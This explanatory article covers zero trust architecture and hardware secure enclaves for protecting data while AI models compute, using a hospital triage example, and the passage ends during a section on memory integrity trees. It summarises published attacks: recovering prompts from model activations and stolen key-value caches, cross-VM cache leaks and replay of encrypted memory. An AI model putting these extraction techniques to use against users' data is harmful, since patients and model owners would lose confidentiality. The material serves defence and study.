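# Zero Trust Architecture and Secure Enclaves for Protecting Data During AI Computation

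## Who can read or change data while an AI system is computing

Protecting data during computation means securing information while a program is working on it, rather than while it is stored on a disk or crossing a network. AI has made this a practical problem for many organisations because they run models on rented machines, and a model normally computes on readable data. Whoever controls the machine can read or change that data. Two recurring techniques are zero trust architecture, which builds networks so that no request is accepted merely because of where it came from, and secure enclaves, which are areas of a computer that the hardware closes off from the computer's own operator. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies recommend using the two together and call such trusted environments essential wherever the accuracy of data directly affects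 what an AI system decides.

Data at rest sits in storage, data in transit crosses a network, and data in use is in a computer's memory or processor while a program works on it. Encryption works well for the first two because a disk or cable only has to hold or carry scrambled bytes. A processor has to add and multiply the actual numbers, so the server decrypts a record before working on it, and the plain values stay in memory until the work is over. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns in *Confidential computing* that unauthorised people may access and modify data during that time. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that a cloud provider can read, without any restriction, the memory of the virtual machines it runs.

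### A hospital, a model company and a cloud provider

A hospital might send patient notes and chest scans to a triage model, which judges how urgently each patient needs a doctor. A software company owns the model and rents the servers from a cloud provider, the operator. *Tyche* (2025), a design for isolating parts of a cloud machine from one another, starts from the same three-party arrangement and assumes that each party distrusts the other two.

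The hospital fears that its notes will leak through the operator's staff or the model company's, and that it will get a wrong answer that looks right. The model company fears that someone will copy its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model computes. Anyone with a copy has the product, and *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how clouds serve language models, puts the computing cost of producing proprietary weights in the millions of dollars. The operator runs other people's code for customers it barely knows, and one of them may try to break out and reach the others.

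These fears concern confidentiality, which means that unauthorised people cannot view data, and integrity, which means that they cannot change it undetected. If an employee of the operator copies a psychiatric note out of memory, confidentiality has failed, even if the triage score comes back correct and on time and nobody at the hospital notices. An intruder could violate integrity without removing any records, by altering the output so that a scan of a collapsed lung is reported as routine. Tampering with the weights or the program would do the same damage as tampering with the scan. For this reason, *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) lists the integrity of code separately from that of data. It was published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that promotes hardware protection for data in use.

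### What encryption, hashes and signatures cover

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble data. The usual method is AES-256, which the NSA describes as the de facto industry standard. It uses a 256-bit key.

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the input changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same string. If the model company publishes the hash of its weights, anyone who loads the file can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

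That comparison is worthless if an attacker published the hash. A digital signature solves this problem. The owner signs with a private key, and everyone else checks the signature with the matching public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given party. Its signer may hold a certificate from someone else, and the chain ends at a root of trust, a key that the checker accepts without further proof. When the hospital connects to the triage service, its software checks the server's certificate, agrees on a symmetric key with the server, and encrypts the notes with that key before sending them.

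None of these measures protects data in use. The server checks the hash of the weights when it loads the file, but someone who can write to the server's memory can change the weights afterward, and the copy on disk will still match the hash.

Homomorphic encryption is the one real exception to the rule that computers work on readable data. It allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so a server can run a model on a query it cannot read. *Cerium* (2025), a system that does this across several GPUs, still leaves the weights readable on the server and does not hide the length of the input or the number of words generated. Encryption alone also does not guarantee that the server ran the right computation, so a malicious server could return a false result. The Confidential Computing Consortium rates the speed of homomorphic encryption as low, compared with medium to high for enclaves.

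### One request through the server

A cloud server has several layers. The host is the physical machine and the software that controls it. A program on the host, the hypervisor, creates virtual machines and divides the hardware among them. Each virtual machine is a guest with its own operating system. The triage service runs in a guest and sends heavy arithmetic to a GPU, a processor built to do many calculations at once.

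| Layer | What is readable there | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Triage service | The note and scan after decryption; the answer before encryption | The model company's staff; an intruder in the service; another customer, if users share stored context |
| Guest operating system | Everything in the service's memory, including weights | The guest's administrators; an intruder who takes over the guest |
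| Hypervisor and host operating system | The guest's whole memory | The operator's administrators; an intruder in the management console; a government that compels the operator |
| Host firmware, which starts the machine | Potentially all memory on the host | The operator; anyone who tampers with the firmware |
| Processor | Values under calculation and recent data in its caches | Another customer on the same chip, through a hardware flaw; the manufacturer |
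| Memory chips and their wiring | The same data on its way to and from the processor | A technician with physical access |
| GPU and its links | Weights, intermediate values, stored context, answer | Host software that controls the GPU; a technician |

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) that a language model's prompts, generated text, stored context and weights are all unencrypted in host memory and on the links between chips. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for encrypting the prompt before it enters the system, keeping the answer encrypted until it reaches an authorised recipient, and protecting the data at every stage in between.

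A thief who copies a language model's intermediate values may be able to recover the input text. The model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different inputs to such models produce different internal numbers. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two inputs that produced the same numbers. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact input from the internal values.

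In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested a case close to the hospital's. They used the weights of a Llama-3 model to recover a medical consultation of 4,112 tokens from its middle layer, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100. Another attack that didn't need the weights still scored 81.6 on inputs of about a thousand tokens.

Stored context is exposed for longer. While a model generates its answer, it keeps a record of every token so far, called the key-value cache, to avoid repeating work. According to *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025), services almost always process, move and store this cache unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of it would slow answers too much. Some enclave-based services even keep it outside the enclave for the same reason.

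Luo and colleagues' most general attack rebuilds the prompt one token at a time. The attacker runs a private copy of the model on a candidate token, compares the resulting cache entry with the stolen one, keeps the token that matches and moves to the next position. Because testing some 100,000 candidates at every position would take too long, the attack starts with the tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It stops searching a position when one candidate's distance from the stolen entry falls more than three standard deviations below the average of its batch. This attack also requires the model's weights, but an operator serving its own model has them, and many services build on models whose weights are public.

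These experiments used text, so they don't show how well a thief could reconstruct a scan from intermediate values, but the scan itself is also in memory.

### How each attacker gets there

Another customer of the same service starts with no special rights, but may be able to recover someone else's prompt if the service lets users share cached context. *CachePrune* (2026) describes an attack in which the customer guesses part of the prompt, observes whether the service reuses cached work, and repeats until the prompt is recovered. Luo and colleagues doubt that this works in practice, because common serving software stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens. The attacker has to guess a whole block at once, which is hopeless by brute force with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. This objection only holds fully if the attacker knows nothing about the text. It is weaker for hospital notes, which often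 follow templates, because an attacker who knows the template may only have to guess a name or a diagnosis.

An attacker may also be able to read data by renting a virtual machine on the same hardware. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues rented ordinary virtual machines on Google's and Amazon's clouds and, with both companies' permission, used them to attack other machines of their own. Processors save time by guessing which instructions they will need and running them early. They discard the results of wrong guesses, but traces of the data stay in the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor. The team made the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, load the target's data in this way, then read the cache from the same processor core through a flaw known since 2018. On Google's cloud, they extracted a web server's private key in 15 hours on average. On Amazon's,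 they got only harmless host data, because the hypervisor there keeps guests' sensitive memory out of its own reach.

The vulnerability affected only older processors, and both companies have since patched it. However, neither company's monitoring detected the attack, which is a reason for caution about ANSSI's view that ordinary virtual machines should protect customers adequately from one another.

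An intruder can attack a virtual machine, called the guest, or the host that runs it. *RealmEye* (2026), a proposal for monitoring protected virtual machines, describes an attacker who enters a guest through a network flaw or a tampered software component. The attacker then installs a rootkit, a program that hides in the operating system, and uses it to steal the model's weights and falsify its results. Breaking into the host gives an attacker access to more machines at once. In *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), the US agency CISA, the NSA and Canada's cyber centre report that Chinese state-sponsored groups have targeted VMware vSphere, a platform for running virtual machines. Once inside, the groups can use its management console to steal copies of virtual machines and extract login credentials from them. At one organisation, they kept access from April 2024 until at least September 2025.

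The operator's own administrators may be able to read or change customer data without breaking in. ANSSI says a malicious administrator can alter a customer's program before it starts and read or write its memory while it runs. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, disputes this for its own machines. It says nobody can log in to the hosts of its Nitro system, and the maintenance commands available to its staff give no access to customer data. But AWS agrees that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access. Administrators' access therefore varies by provider, and a hospital has only the provider's word for how much they have unless it can check for itself.

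A technician with physical access to the machine can bypass the software. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists techniques that include removing memory chips to read their contents, monitoring the wires between components, and plugging a malicious device into a port.

A government with a legal order can compel any of these people to use their access on its behalf. An operator can hand over whatever data it can access, which is less if it cannot read a guest's memory. ANSSI also considers attackers powerful enough to coerce suppliers, and groups them with chip manufacturers, who could copy the secret keys inside the processors.

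### The trusted computing base and the threat model

Each attacker gets in through some component that the hospital depends on. Together, these components form the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A bug in any one of them can undo the security of the entire system, so a smaller base is generally safer.

Confidential computing aims to remove the operator from the trusted computing base, the set of components that data security depends on. It does this by running computations inside hardware-based enclaves that outsiders can check. The Confidential Computing Consortium argues that a breach in one layer can defeat the security of every layer above it. A program in the guest therefore cannot defend itself against the hypervisor underneath, so the protection has to start in the chip.

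| Component | Ordinary virtual machine | With the operator removed |
|---|---|---|
| Triage service and guest operating system | In the base | In the base |
| Hypervisor and host operating system | In the base | Out |
| Host firmware | In the base | Out |
| Processor and its built-in firmware | In the base | In the base |
| GPU, where the model uses one | In the base | In the base |

In real deployments, the trusted computing base can be larger than the table shows. ANSSI points out that cloud providers often supply the firmware that starts the guest, which puts some of the operator's code back in the base. If the triage service also relies on the operator to manage its keys or database, the base in effect includes the operator's entire environment.

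The guest's own software also remains in the trusted computing base. The Confidential Computing Consortium, in *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), states that confidential computing does not protect against vulnerabilities inside the guest. A rootkit inside the guest would work as well as it does without confidential computing, and *RealmEye* notes that a hypervisor that cannot read the guest's memory cannot scan it for rootkits.

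Whether the remaining base is good enough depends on the threat model, which states which attackers a protection should withstand and what powers they have. Threat models differ on physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium says the technology should address basic ones, such as listening on the memory wiring, and excludes only long or invasive work on the chip. ANSSI reads the hardware vendors' security targets as excluding all physical attacks, along with attacks by manufacturers and their supply chains. Neither body expects enclaves to keep a service running, since an operator can always switch the machine off.

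The right purchase for the hospital depends on which attack it expects. If it worries about a curious employee at the cloud provider, removing the hypervisor from the trusted computing base addresses that risk. If it expects a targeted attack by the provider, ANSSI advises finding a provider it trusts or running the model on its own hardware in a room it controls.

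## Zero trust: how each access request is decided

A hospital that sends patient notes to a triage service must decide who may open those notes, on which devices and for how long. Zero trust is a way of making such decisions one request at a time. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the standard definition of zero trust as a collection of ideas for minimising uncertainty when enforcing "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the organisation treats as already compromised. Least privilege means that users get only the access their task needs, such as permission to read a record but not to change it. A zero trust architecture is an organisation's plan for applying these ideas, including the components, workflows and access policies.

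The older approach was to defend the network's perimeter. An organisation put a firewall, which filters traffic, between its internal network and the internet. People who logged in on the inside could reach a broad range of systems. An intruder who got past the firewall could reach them too, by moving from one internal machine to the next, which security specialists call lateral movement. Remote work and cloud services weakened the approach further by putting many users and much of the data outside the firewall.

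Before the term "zero trust" existed, US defence agencies published a strategy called "black core", which focused on securing individual transactions instead of the perimeter. In 2004, the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security specialists, publicised the similar idea of "de-perimeterisation". John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester later coined the term "zero trust".

### The seven tenets

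Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets, which they describe as ideals that an organisation may not fully achieve:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect. For the hospital, this includes the record database and the triage service.
2. The organisation secures all communication, wherever it takes place. A request from a hospital ward has to meet the same requirements as one from a café.
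3. Users get access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege that the task needs. Access to the scan archive does not open the payroll system.
4. Access policies take account of changing conditions, including the user's identity and behaviour, the software, the state of the device, and the time and place.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of its devices and trusts none of them by default. It may refuse connections from a device with a known flaw.
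6. The organisation checks identity and permission before it grants access, and keeps checking during the session.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve its policies.

Rose and colleagues allow a per-request decision to rely on an evaluation of the user made "sometime recently" rather than immediately before the session, as long as access to one resource never automatically grants access to another. The tenets don't cover anonymous members of the public, since a hospital, for example, cannot dictate what software visitors to its website run.

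### From request to session

The subject is whoever or whatever makes the request, usually a combination of a user, an application and a device. A policy enforcement point sits between the subject and the resource and opens and closes connections between them. It may be a gateway in front of a database, sometimes paired with a program on the user's laptop. The policy engine decides who gets a connection, and the policy administrator carries out the engine's decisions.

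A typical request goes through these steps:

1. The enforcement point intercepts the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
2. The policy engine runs a trust algorithm, the procedure that turns the available evidence into a decision, and logs the result.
3. If the engine approves the request, the policy administrator creates a credential for this session and configures the enforcement point to open an encrypted connection.
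4. During the session, the engine reassesses the evidence. The policy administrator can pause the connection until the user logs in again, or order the enforcement point to close it.

These control messages travel on a network logically separate from the one that carries the organisation's ordinary data, so an intruder on a doctor's laptop shouldn't be able to send commands directly to the policy engine.

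The trust algorithm uses five kinds of input. The request names the resource and includes details such as the laptop's operating system version. A subject database holds accounts, roles and sometimes past behaviour, while an asset database holds the known state of each device. The resource's owners set minimum requirements, such as login with more than one factor. Threat intelligence feeds supply news of attacks and newly discovered flaws.

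Organisations can combine these inputs in two ways. A criteria-based algorithm approves a request only if it meets every condition on a list. A score-based algorithm gives each input a value, multiplies it by a weight that reflects its importance, and approves the request if the total exceeds the resource's threshold. In its simplest form, with values *x* and weights *w*, the rule is:

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ > threshold

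Algorithms also differ in whether they use history. A singular algorithm evaluates each request in isolation, which is faster, while a contextual algorithm compares the request with the subject's recent behaviour.

### A doctor requests a patient's notes

Suppose an emergency doctor opens the triage application on a hospital laptop at 2 p.m. and requests one patient's notes from the record database. She has logged in with a password and a code from her phone. The laptop has every current security patch, the application is on the approved list, and the threat feeds contain nothing about either. She normally opens 20 to 30 records a day, and this is her 25th. The database's owners require an emergency department role, a two-factor login and a fully patched hospital device. She meets all the conditions, so the engine approves a session that lets her read the notes and send them to the triage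 service.

If the laptop lacks a critical patch, a criteria-based algorithm denies the same request, even though her identity is not in doubt. A score-based algorithm might also deny it, or might let her read the notes but not edit them. The table shows how scoring could work, using invented weights and values and a threshold of 0.8.

| Request | Identity (weight 0.4) | Device (weight 0.3) | Behaviour (weight 0.3) | Total | Decision |
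|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.97 | Approve |
| Laptop lacks a critical patch | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.76 | Refuse, or allow reading only |
| 120th record of the day | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.73 | Refuse, or require a new login |

In a scoring system, a high value for one factor can offset a low value for another. If the hospital gave the unpatched laptop a value of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the total would be 0.82 and the system would approve the request. A hospital that never wants unpatched laptops to reach patient records should make patching a fixed condition.

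A contextual algorithm can catch an unusual volume of requests that a singular algorithm may miss, because each request looks legitimate by itself. Rose and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day and suddenly requests more than 100. But there can be a legitimate reason for a high count. After a train crash, an emergency doctor may have good reason to open 120 records, and a wrongful refusal could delay treatment. Rose and colleagues expect some wrongful refusals when an organisation first introduces the system, and advise adjusting the criteria or weights during a tuning period.

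Conditions can also change after the session starts. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell et al., 2025) describes 19 example systems that NIST built in a laboratory with 24 technology companies. In one test scenario, a device stops meeting the security requirements partway through a session, which should end the user's access. In another, the system refuses a request from a non-compliant device, then grants access after someone fixes the device and the user tries again.

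### AI systems as resources and subjects

The triage service is a resource when the doctor sends it notes to assess, and a subject when it retrieves an earlier scan from the hospital's archive. NIST's definitions cover both roles, since resources include computing services and subjects include applications and other non-human entities. Borchert and colleagues include scenarios in which one service calls another. The system authenticates both services, and the organisation's policy determines whether the call goes through.

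These categories are general, though, and the practice guide covers conventional equipment such as laptops, servers and mobile devices. Rose and colleagues discuss AI directly when they consider software agents that help manage the security system. They leave open how such agents should prove their identity, and warn that an attacker might trick one into granting extra access.

Few organisations seem to have worked this out. Route Fifty's *From Policy to Practice* describes a survey of 275 US federal IT and security leaders. Nearly all agreed that zero trust should govern AI like any other identity, but only 11% had fully integrated AI into their architecture. The page promotes a downloadable report and gives no details of how the surveyors chose respondents, so the figure is only a rough indication.

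### Progress toward adoption

A policy engine needs good information, but NIST's laboratory systems couldn't always supply it. Borchert and colleagues found that many products from different vendors did not work together without custom engineering. In one system, Microsoft's device manager could send warnings about non-compliant devices to a Forescout product, but that product could not send warnings back. As a result, Microsoft's login service could not block some devices that Forescout had flagged.

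Large organisations may also run several policy engines that don't share data. One engine may have data showing that a laptop is non-compliant, while another has data showing that the laptop's user has behaved suspiciously, so neither can base its decision on both facts. The organisation's policies are scattered among the engines too, which makes them hard to review as a whole.

The most recent evidence on US government adoption of zero trust is *Cybersecurity* (2026), a November report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO compared the zero trust plans of 22 civilian agencies with selected guidance from NIST and the White House budget office, and interviewed officials. As of August 2026, five agencies had addressed all the selected guidance and 17 had not. GAO made 40 recommendations to those 17 agencies, of which 13 agreed and four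 neither agreed nor disagreed. Officials gave several reasons for the gaps, including limited staff and funding.

FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026) has a misleading headline, because GAO assessed the agencies' plans, not how much of their zero trust architecture was running. According to the article, twenty agencies had fully developed plans, and NASA had a partial one. The Department of Health and Human Services had no central plan and instead tracked progress across its many component agencies. Thirteen agencies had fully documented their zero trust progress on all their most important systems, six had done so partly, and three had not.

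Some of the gaps are basic. GAO told the departments of Agriculture, Education, Energy, and Health and Human Services to finish identifying the actors in their IT systems. Rose and colleagues point out that a policy engine cannot evaluate a request without enough information to identify the subject.

Agencies with complete plans still face practical obstacles. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, was one of the five agencies that addressed all the guidance. Yet FedTech's *zero trust strategies help federal agencies improve visibility and control* (2026) lists it among agencies with older systems, many of which cannot easily support advanced authentication or continuous monitoring. GAO's November review did not cover the military, but in June 2025 GAO found that 4 of the Defense Department's 24 major IT business programs had no plan for meeting a 2027 zero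 trust deadline.

### The parts that remain trusted

Despite its name, zero trust depends on trusted components. The hospital relies on the policy engine to apply the rules correctly and on the policy administrator to carry out its decisions. It also relies on its identity provider, the system that manages accounts and confirms who is logging in, and on whoever issues its digital certificates. If any of these produces a wrong result, the hospital may give the wrong person access.

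Some trust also remains in the area beyond each enforcement point. Rose and colleagues compare this area to an airport's departure gates, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted. Zero trust shrinks the area by moving checkpoints closer to each resource, but a checkpoint cannot control what happens past it.

Multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, is only one input to the decision. The doctor with the unpatched laptop passed it and could still be refused. Network segmentation divides a network into zones with a gateway between them. An organisation can build zero trust this way if the gateways check each request against current policy, but a fixed firewall rule that admits every machine in a zone still grants trust by location. NIST also calls a group of resources behind a shared gateway an "enclave", a meaning unrelated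 to hardware enclaves.

### Stolen credentials, a compromised policy engine and a host administrator

An attacker who steals the doctor's password also needs the phone code and an acceptable device to get her access. With all three, the attacker can make requests that look genuine. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that someone with an employee's credentials and work device may still reach whatever that employee can. CISA's account of stolen login credentials showed that this threat is realistic.

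Zero trust limits the damage in this case. The doctor's account cannot open the payroll system or the model's weights, and a contextual algorithm may detect a bulk download, though it is less likely to detect a slow theft. If the doctor opens 25 records a day and the thief takes five more, the total stays within her normal range, and after 30 days the thief has 150 patients' notes.

A compromised policy engine is more serious, because an attacker who can edit its rules can approve any request, and the enforcement points will open the connection however suspicious the evidence. An attacker who can only read the rules still learns which accounts are most worth stealing. Rose and colleagues advise organisations to log and audit every change to the engine's configuration, which may expose an attack but won't necessarily prevent it. They also suggest running copies of the engine in several places,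 because losing it could stop the organisation from working.

Even after the policy engine approves the doctor's legitimate request and the notes reach the triage service, a cloud provider's host administrator who controls the hypervisor can still copy the notes from memory or change the triage score. The administrator never asks the hospital's system for access, so the policy engine has no request to refuse or log. This happens past the enforcement point, where the hospital's policy no longer applies.

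The operator could apply zero trust to its own staff by checking every request to log in to a host. That would make unauthorised access harder, but the operator would set the policy and run the engine, and the hospital would have to trust it to do both properly. An administrator approved to carry out maintenance might still be able to read the memory.

Checking the server's condition doesn't solve the problem either. NIST's reference design calls for regular checks on both the user's device and the machine that hosts a resource. Borchert and colleagues report that two of their earliest systems checked only the user and the user's device. Even a system that does check the server may rely on a program inside the virtual machine, which the host's administrator can tamper with.

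Rose and colleagues also describe running applications in virtual machines or similar compartments to protect them from a possibly compromised host. An ordinary virtual machine does not protect applications from its own hypervisor. A hardware-signed report of what the server is running could give the policy engine better evidence, but the notes would be safe from the administrator only if the hardware also kept the hypervisor out of the memory that holds them.

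## Secure enclaves: keeping a computation from the owner of the machine

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an area of a computer where the processor stops the host, including the hypervisor, from reading or altering code and data. ANSSI notes that an enclave consists only of memory and processor time and shares the machine's processor and memory chips with the host. Disks, network cards and other devices are outside the enclave.

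The Confidential Computing Consortium requires an enclave to provide "a level of assurance" that unauthorised parties cannot view or change its data, or change its code. This is a modest requirement, meant to make spying not worthwhile for the operator, and the consortium accepts that governments and some academic laboratories may still find it worthwhile.

The customer can choose whether to hide the code itself from the host. The processor needs a readable program to start from, so the host can see whatever the customer loads first. A model company that wants to hide its weights has to start the enclave with a small program that contains no secrets, then load the weights from encrypted storage.

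### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

An enclave's memory can have three separate properties: confidentiality, integrity, and freshness. Freshness means that a read returns the latest value written, not an older, once-valid one.

Suppose the triage service records a patient as "routine" at 2:00 and changes the record to "urgent" at 2:05, after seeing the scan. A host that can't decrypt the record could still overwrite it with random bytes. The host learns nothing, so the record stays confidential, but the service now reads garbage. AMD (2020), in the white paper that introduced its current design, notes that the consequences are hard to predict because software generally doesn't detect that its memory has changed.

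Integrity can also hold without confidentiality. If the service stored its records in readable form, each with a tag computed from the record and a secret key, a technician could read every record, but the service could detect any change because the tag would no longer match.

Neither property guarantees freshness, so the host can still mount a replay attack. Suppose the service encrypts and tags its records. The host copies the encrypted "routine" record and its tag at 2:00 and puts both back at 2:06. The tag is correct because the service did write that record, so the service reads "routine" and the patient waits.

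AMD's definition of "integrity" includes freshness. Under it, a virtual machine reading its private memory must get either the value it last wrote or an error. The distinction between integrity and freshness matters because some chips can detect altered data but not replayed data.

### The main designs

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, protect part of a program, called an enclave. The model company would put the code that decrypts notes and runs the model inside the enclave, and leave the networking code outside. In the doctoral thesis *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, Wilke (2025) compares the outside code's use of the enclave to calling a procedure on a remote machine. The outside code can enter the enclave only at fixed points. When an interrupt arrives, the processor saves the enclave's working state in protected memory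 before returning control to the host.

SGX leaves little software in the trusted computing base, which makes that software easier to review. But developers have to split their programs in two, and an SGX enclave can't run an operating system. ANSSI observes that developers built frameworks to fit entire applications into enclaves, which gave up much of the advantage of a small trusted computing base.

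AMD and Intel later designed enclaves that hold a whole virtual machine, so customers can run existing applications inside them without rewriting the code. AMD's first version, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), from 2016, encrypted the virtual machine's memory. A 2017 update also encrypted the processor's registers whenever the hypervisor took over. Both assumed that the hypervisor might have bugs but was not malicious. The 2020 version, SEV-SNP, treats the hypervisor as malicious and adds protection against tampering and replay. A small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, manages the encryption keys.

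Intel's equivalent, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), relies on the TDX Module, Intel-signed software that runs in a special processor mode between the hypervisor and the protected guests. The hypervisor still decides which guest runs and how much memory it gets, but it has to go through the module to act on a guest. Customers can inspect the module's source code. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga et al., 2023) points out that customers still have to trust that Intel built the signed version from that code.

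Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) also protects whole virtual machines. It places them in a separate "realm world", and a table records which world each piece of memory belongs to. Only a highly privileged program called the Monitor can change the table.

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists AWS Nitro Enclaves alongside these designs, but Nitro keeps the operator, Amazon, in the trusted computing base because Amazon's hypervisor enforces the isolation. The hypervisor splits off part of a customer's virtual machine, gives it its own processor cores and memory, and provides no disk, outside network connection or administrator login. This shuts out the customer's own staff and any intruder in the original virtual machine.

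| Design | What it encloses | What the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of a program | Intel's processor, firmware and attestation software; the code in the enclave |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | AMD's processor, Secure Processor and firmware; everything in the guest |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Intel's processor, TDX Module and attestation software; everything in the guest |
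| Arm CCA | A virtual machine | The chip, the Monitor and related firmware; everything in the guest |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from the customer's own | Amazon's hardware and hypervisor; everything in the enclave |

In choosing between SGX and a confidential virtual machine, the hospital is partly choosing whose mistakes to risk. SGX exposes it to bugs in the enclave code, which may be a few thousand or a few million lines long, depending on how the model company builds the service. A confidential virtual machine also exposes it to flaws in a full operating system.

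### What happens when the service writes and reads a value

Suppose the triage service runs in a confidential virtual machine and writes "urgent" to memory. The processor takes these steps:

1. It checks whether the guest has marked that page of memory as private. Guests also have shared pages, which they use to exchange data with disks and network cards. The enclave doesn't protect shared pages, so the guest has to encrypt any sensitive data it puts there.
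2. It translates the address. Each guest has its own numbering of memory, and a second set of tables converts a guest address into a real location in the memory chips.
3. It checks that the location belongs to this guest.
4. It keeps the value in readable form in its caches while it works. When the value leaves for the memory chips, an encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts it with the guest's key.
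5. When the service reads the value back from memory, the processor translates and checks the address again, and the engine decrypts the data.

The host never holds the key that encrypts a protected guest's memory. On AMD chips, a hardware random number generator produces the key, and the chip stores it in registers that software can't read. On Intel chips, the hypervisor picks an identification number for the key, and the TDX Module has the processor generate the key. Each memory request carries the number, which the encryption engine uses to look up the key in an internal table. Software outside the special processor mode can't use the numbers reserved for protected guests (Intel, 2026).

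The two companies handle the ownership check differently. AMD leaves the second set of address tables under the hypervisor's control and checks the resulting address against a Reverse Map Table. According to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article on SEV-SNP, this table has a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory. On a server with a terabyte of memory, the table takes up about 4 gigabytes. Each entry records the page's owner and, if the owner is a guest, the guest address where the page belongs. If the hypervisor maps the page to the wrong guest or the wrong address, the processor blocks the access.

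The table alone would not stop the hypervisor from assigning two real pages to the same guest address and switching between them. The guest could then write "urgent" to one page and later read "routine" from the other. To prevent this, AMD marks every newly assigned page as unvalidated, and only the guest can validate it. A well-written guest validates each address only once, so if the hypervisor later swaps in another page, the guest gets an error instead of old data. Part of AMD's protection against replay therefore depends on the guest's operating system correctly tracking which addresses it has validated.

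Intel's TDX takes control of translation for private pages by splitting the second set of tables in two. The hypervisor manages the tables for shared pages, and the TDX Module manages the Secure Extended Page Tables for private pages. The secure tables are encrypted with the guest's key, and the hypervisor can change them only by sending requests to the module. Wilke notes that the module does not assign the same real page to two guests as private memory.

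Intel also keeps an ownership bit for each 64-byte line of memory. The bit is 1 if the last write came from a protected guest or the TDX Module, and 0 otherwise. On many servers, the bit is stored in the spare memory used for correcting errors. The processor fetches that memory anyway, so checking the bit doesn't slow down memory traffic.

| What the host tries | AMD SEV-SNP, as designed in 2020 | Intel TDX |
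|---|---|---|
| Read a private page | It gets the encrypted bytes | It gets a fixed pattern |
| Write to a private page | The processor blocks the write | The write succeeds, but the guest's next read causes a fatal error |
| Swap one private page for another | The guest gets an error | The host has to go through the TDX Module |

Under Intel's approach, a malicious host can destroy the triage service's data but can't get the service to accept a forged value.

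### AES-XTS and repeated values

AMD and Intel both encrypt memory with AES in 16-byte blocks. If they used plain AES, every copy of the same block would look identical in memory. They avoid this by mixing in a number called a tweak, which depends on the block's address. Intel calls its method AES-XTS, and AMD uses a close relative. For a block of data *P*, a key *K* and a tweak *T*, the encrypted block *C* is:

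*C* = AES*ₖ*(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or, which flips the bits of one number wherever the other has a 1. The word "urgent" therefore encrypts differently at two addresses.

Nothing in the formula changes with time, though. Until the key or the tweak changes, the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted block, which is what cryptographers mean by deterministic encryption. In this example, with invented encrypted values, the service writes to one address three times:

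| Time | Value written | Encrypted block in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | routine | 7F A1 3C … |
| 2:05 | urgent | C4 09 E2 … |
| 2:10 | routine | 7F A1 3C … |

Someone who can watch the memory learns, without the key, that the value changed at 2:05 and changed back at 2:10. If they also know that every patient starts as "routine", they can work out the whole history. Intel describes the method as a codebook. An attacker can build a separate dictionary for each 16-byte block and use it to recognise repeated values.

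Deterministic encryption works well against a thief who removes the memory chips and gets a single snapshot. It's weaker against someone who can keep watching the memory, especially if the data takes only a few possible values, as a triage score does. Programmers can add random bytes to a sensitive value, but Intel warns that adding them only once just enlarges the dictionary an attacker needs. They have to use new random bytes on every write, which uses extra memory.

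When the host reads a private page, TDX returns a fixed pattern, so software on the host can't collect encrypted blocks. SEV-SNP originally let the hypervisor read the encrypted blocks because AMD reasoned that encryption already protected the data. Wilke's thesis shows that this reasoning was wrong, because repeated reads were enough to recover secret keys from programs running in SEV-SNP guests.

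### How server chips lost the integrity tree

Early SGX had stronger memory protection than any current server design. It encrypted each write using a new counter value, so writing the same data twice produced different ciphertexts. It also stored a tag for each memory block, computed partly from the counter.

An attacker might still try to put back an old block together with its old tag and counter. Early SGX prevented this with an integrity tree, in which a higher-level counter protected each group of counters, and so on up to a root stored inside the processor. To replay an old block, an attacker would have to restore every counter on the path to the root, including the root itself, which the attacker could not change.

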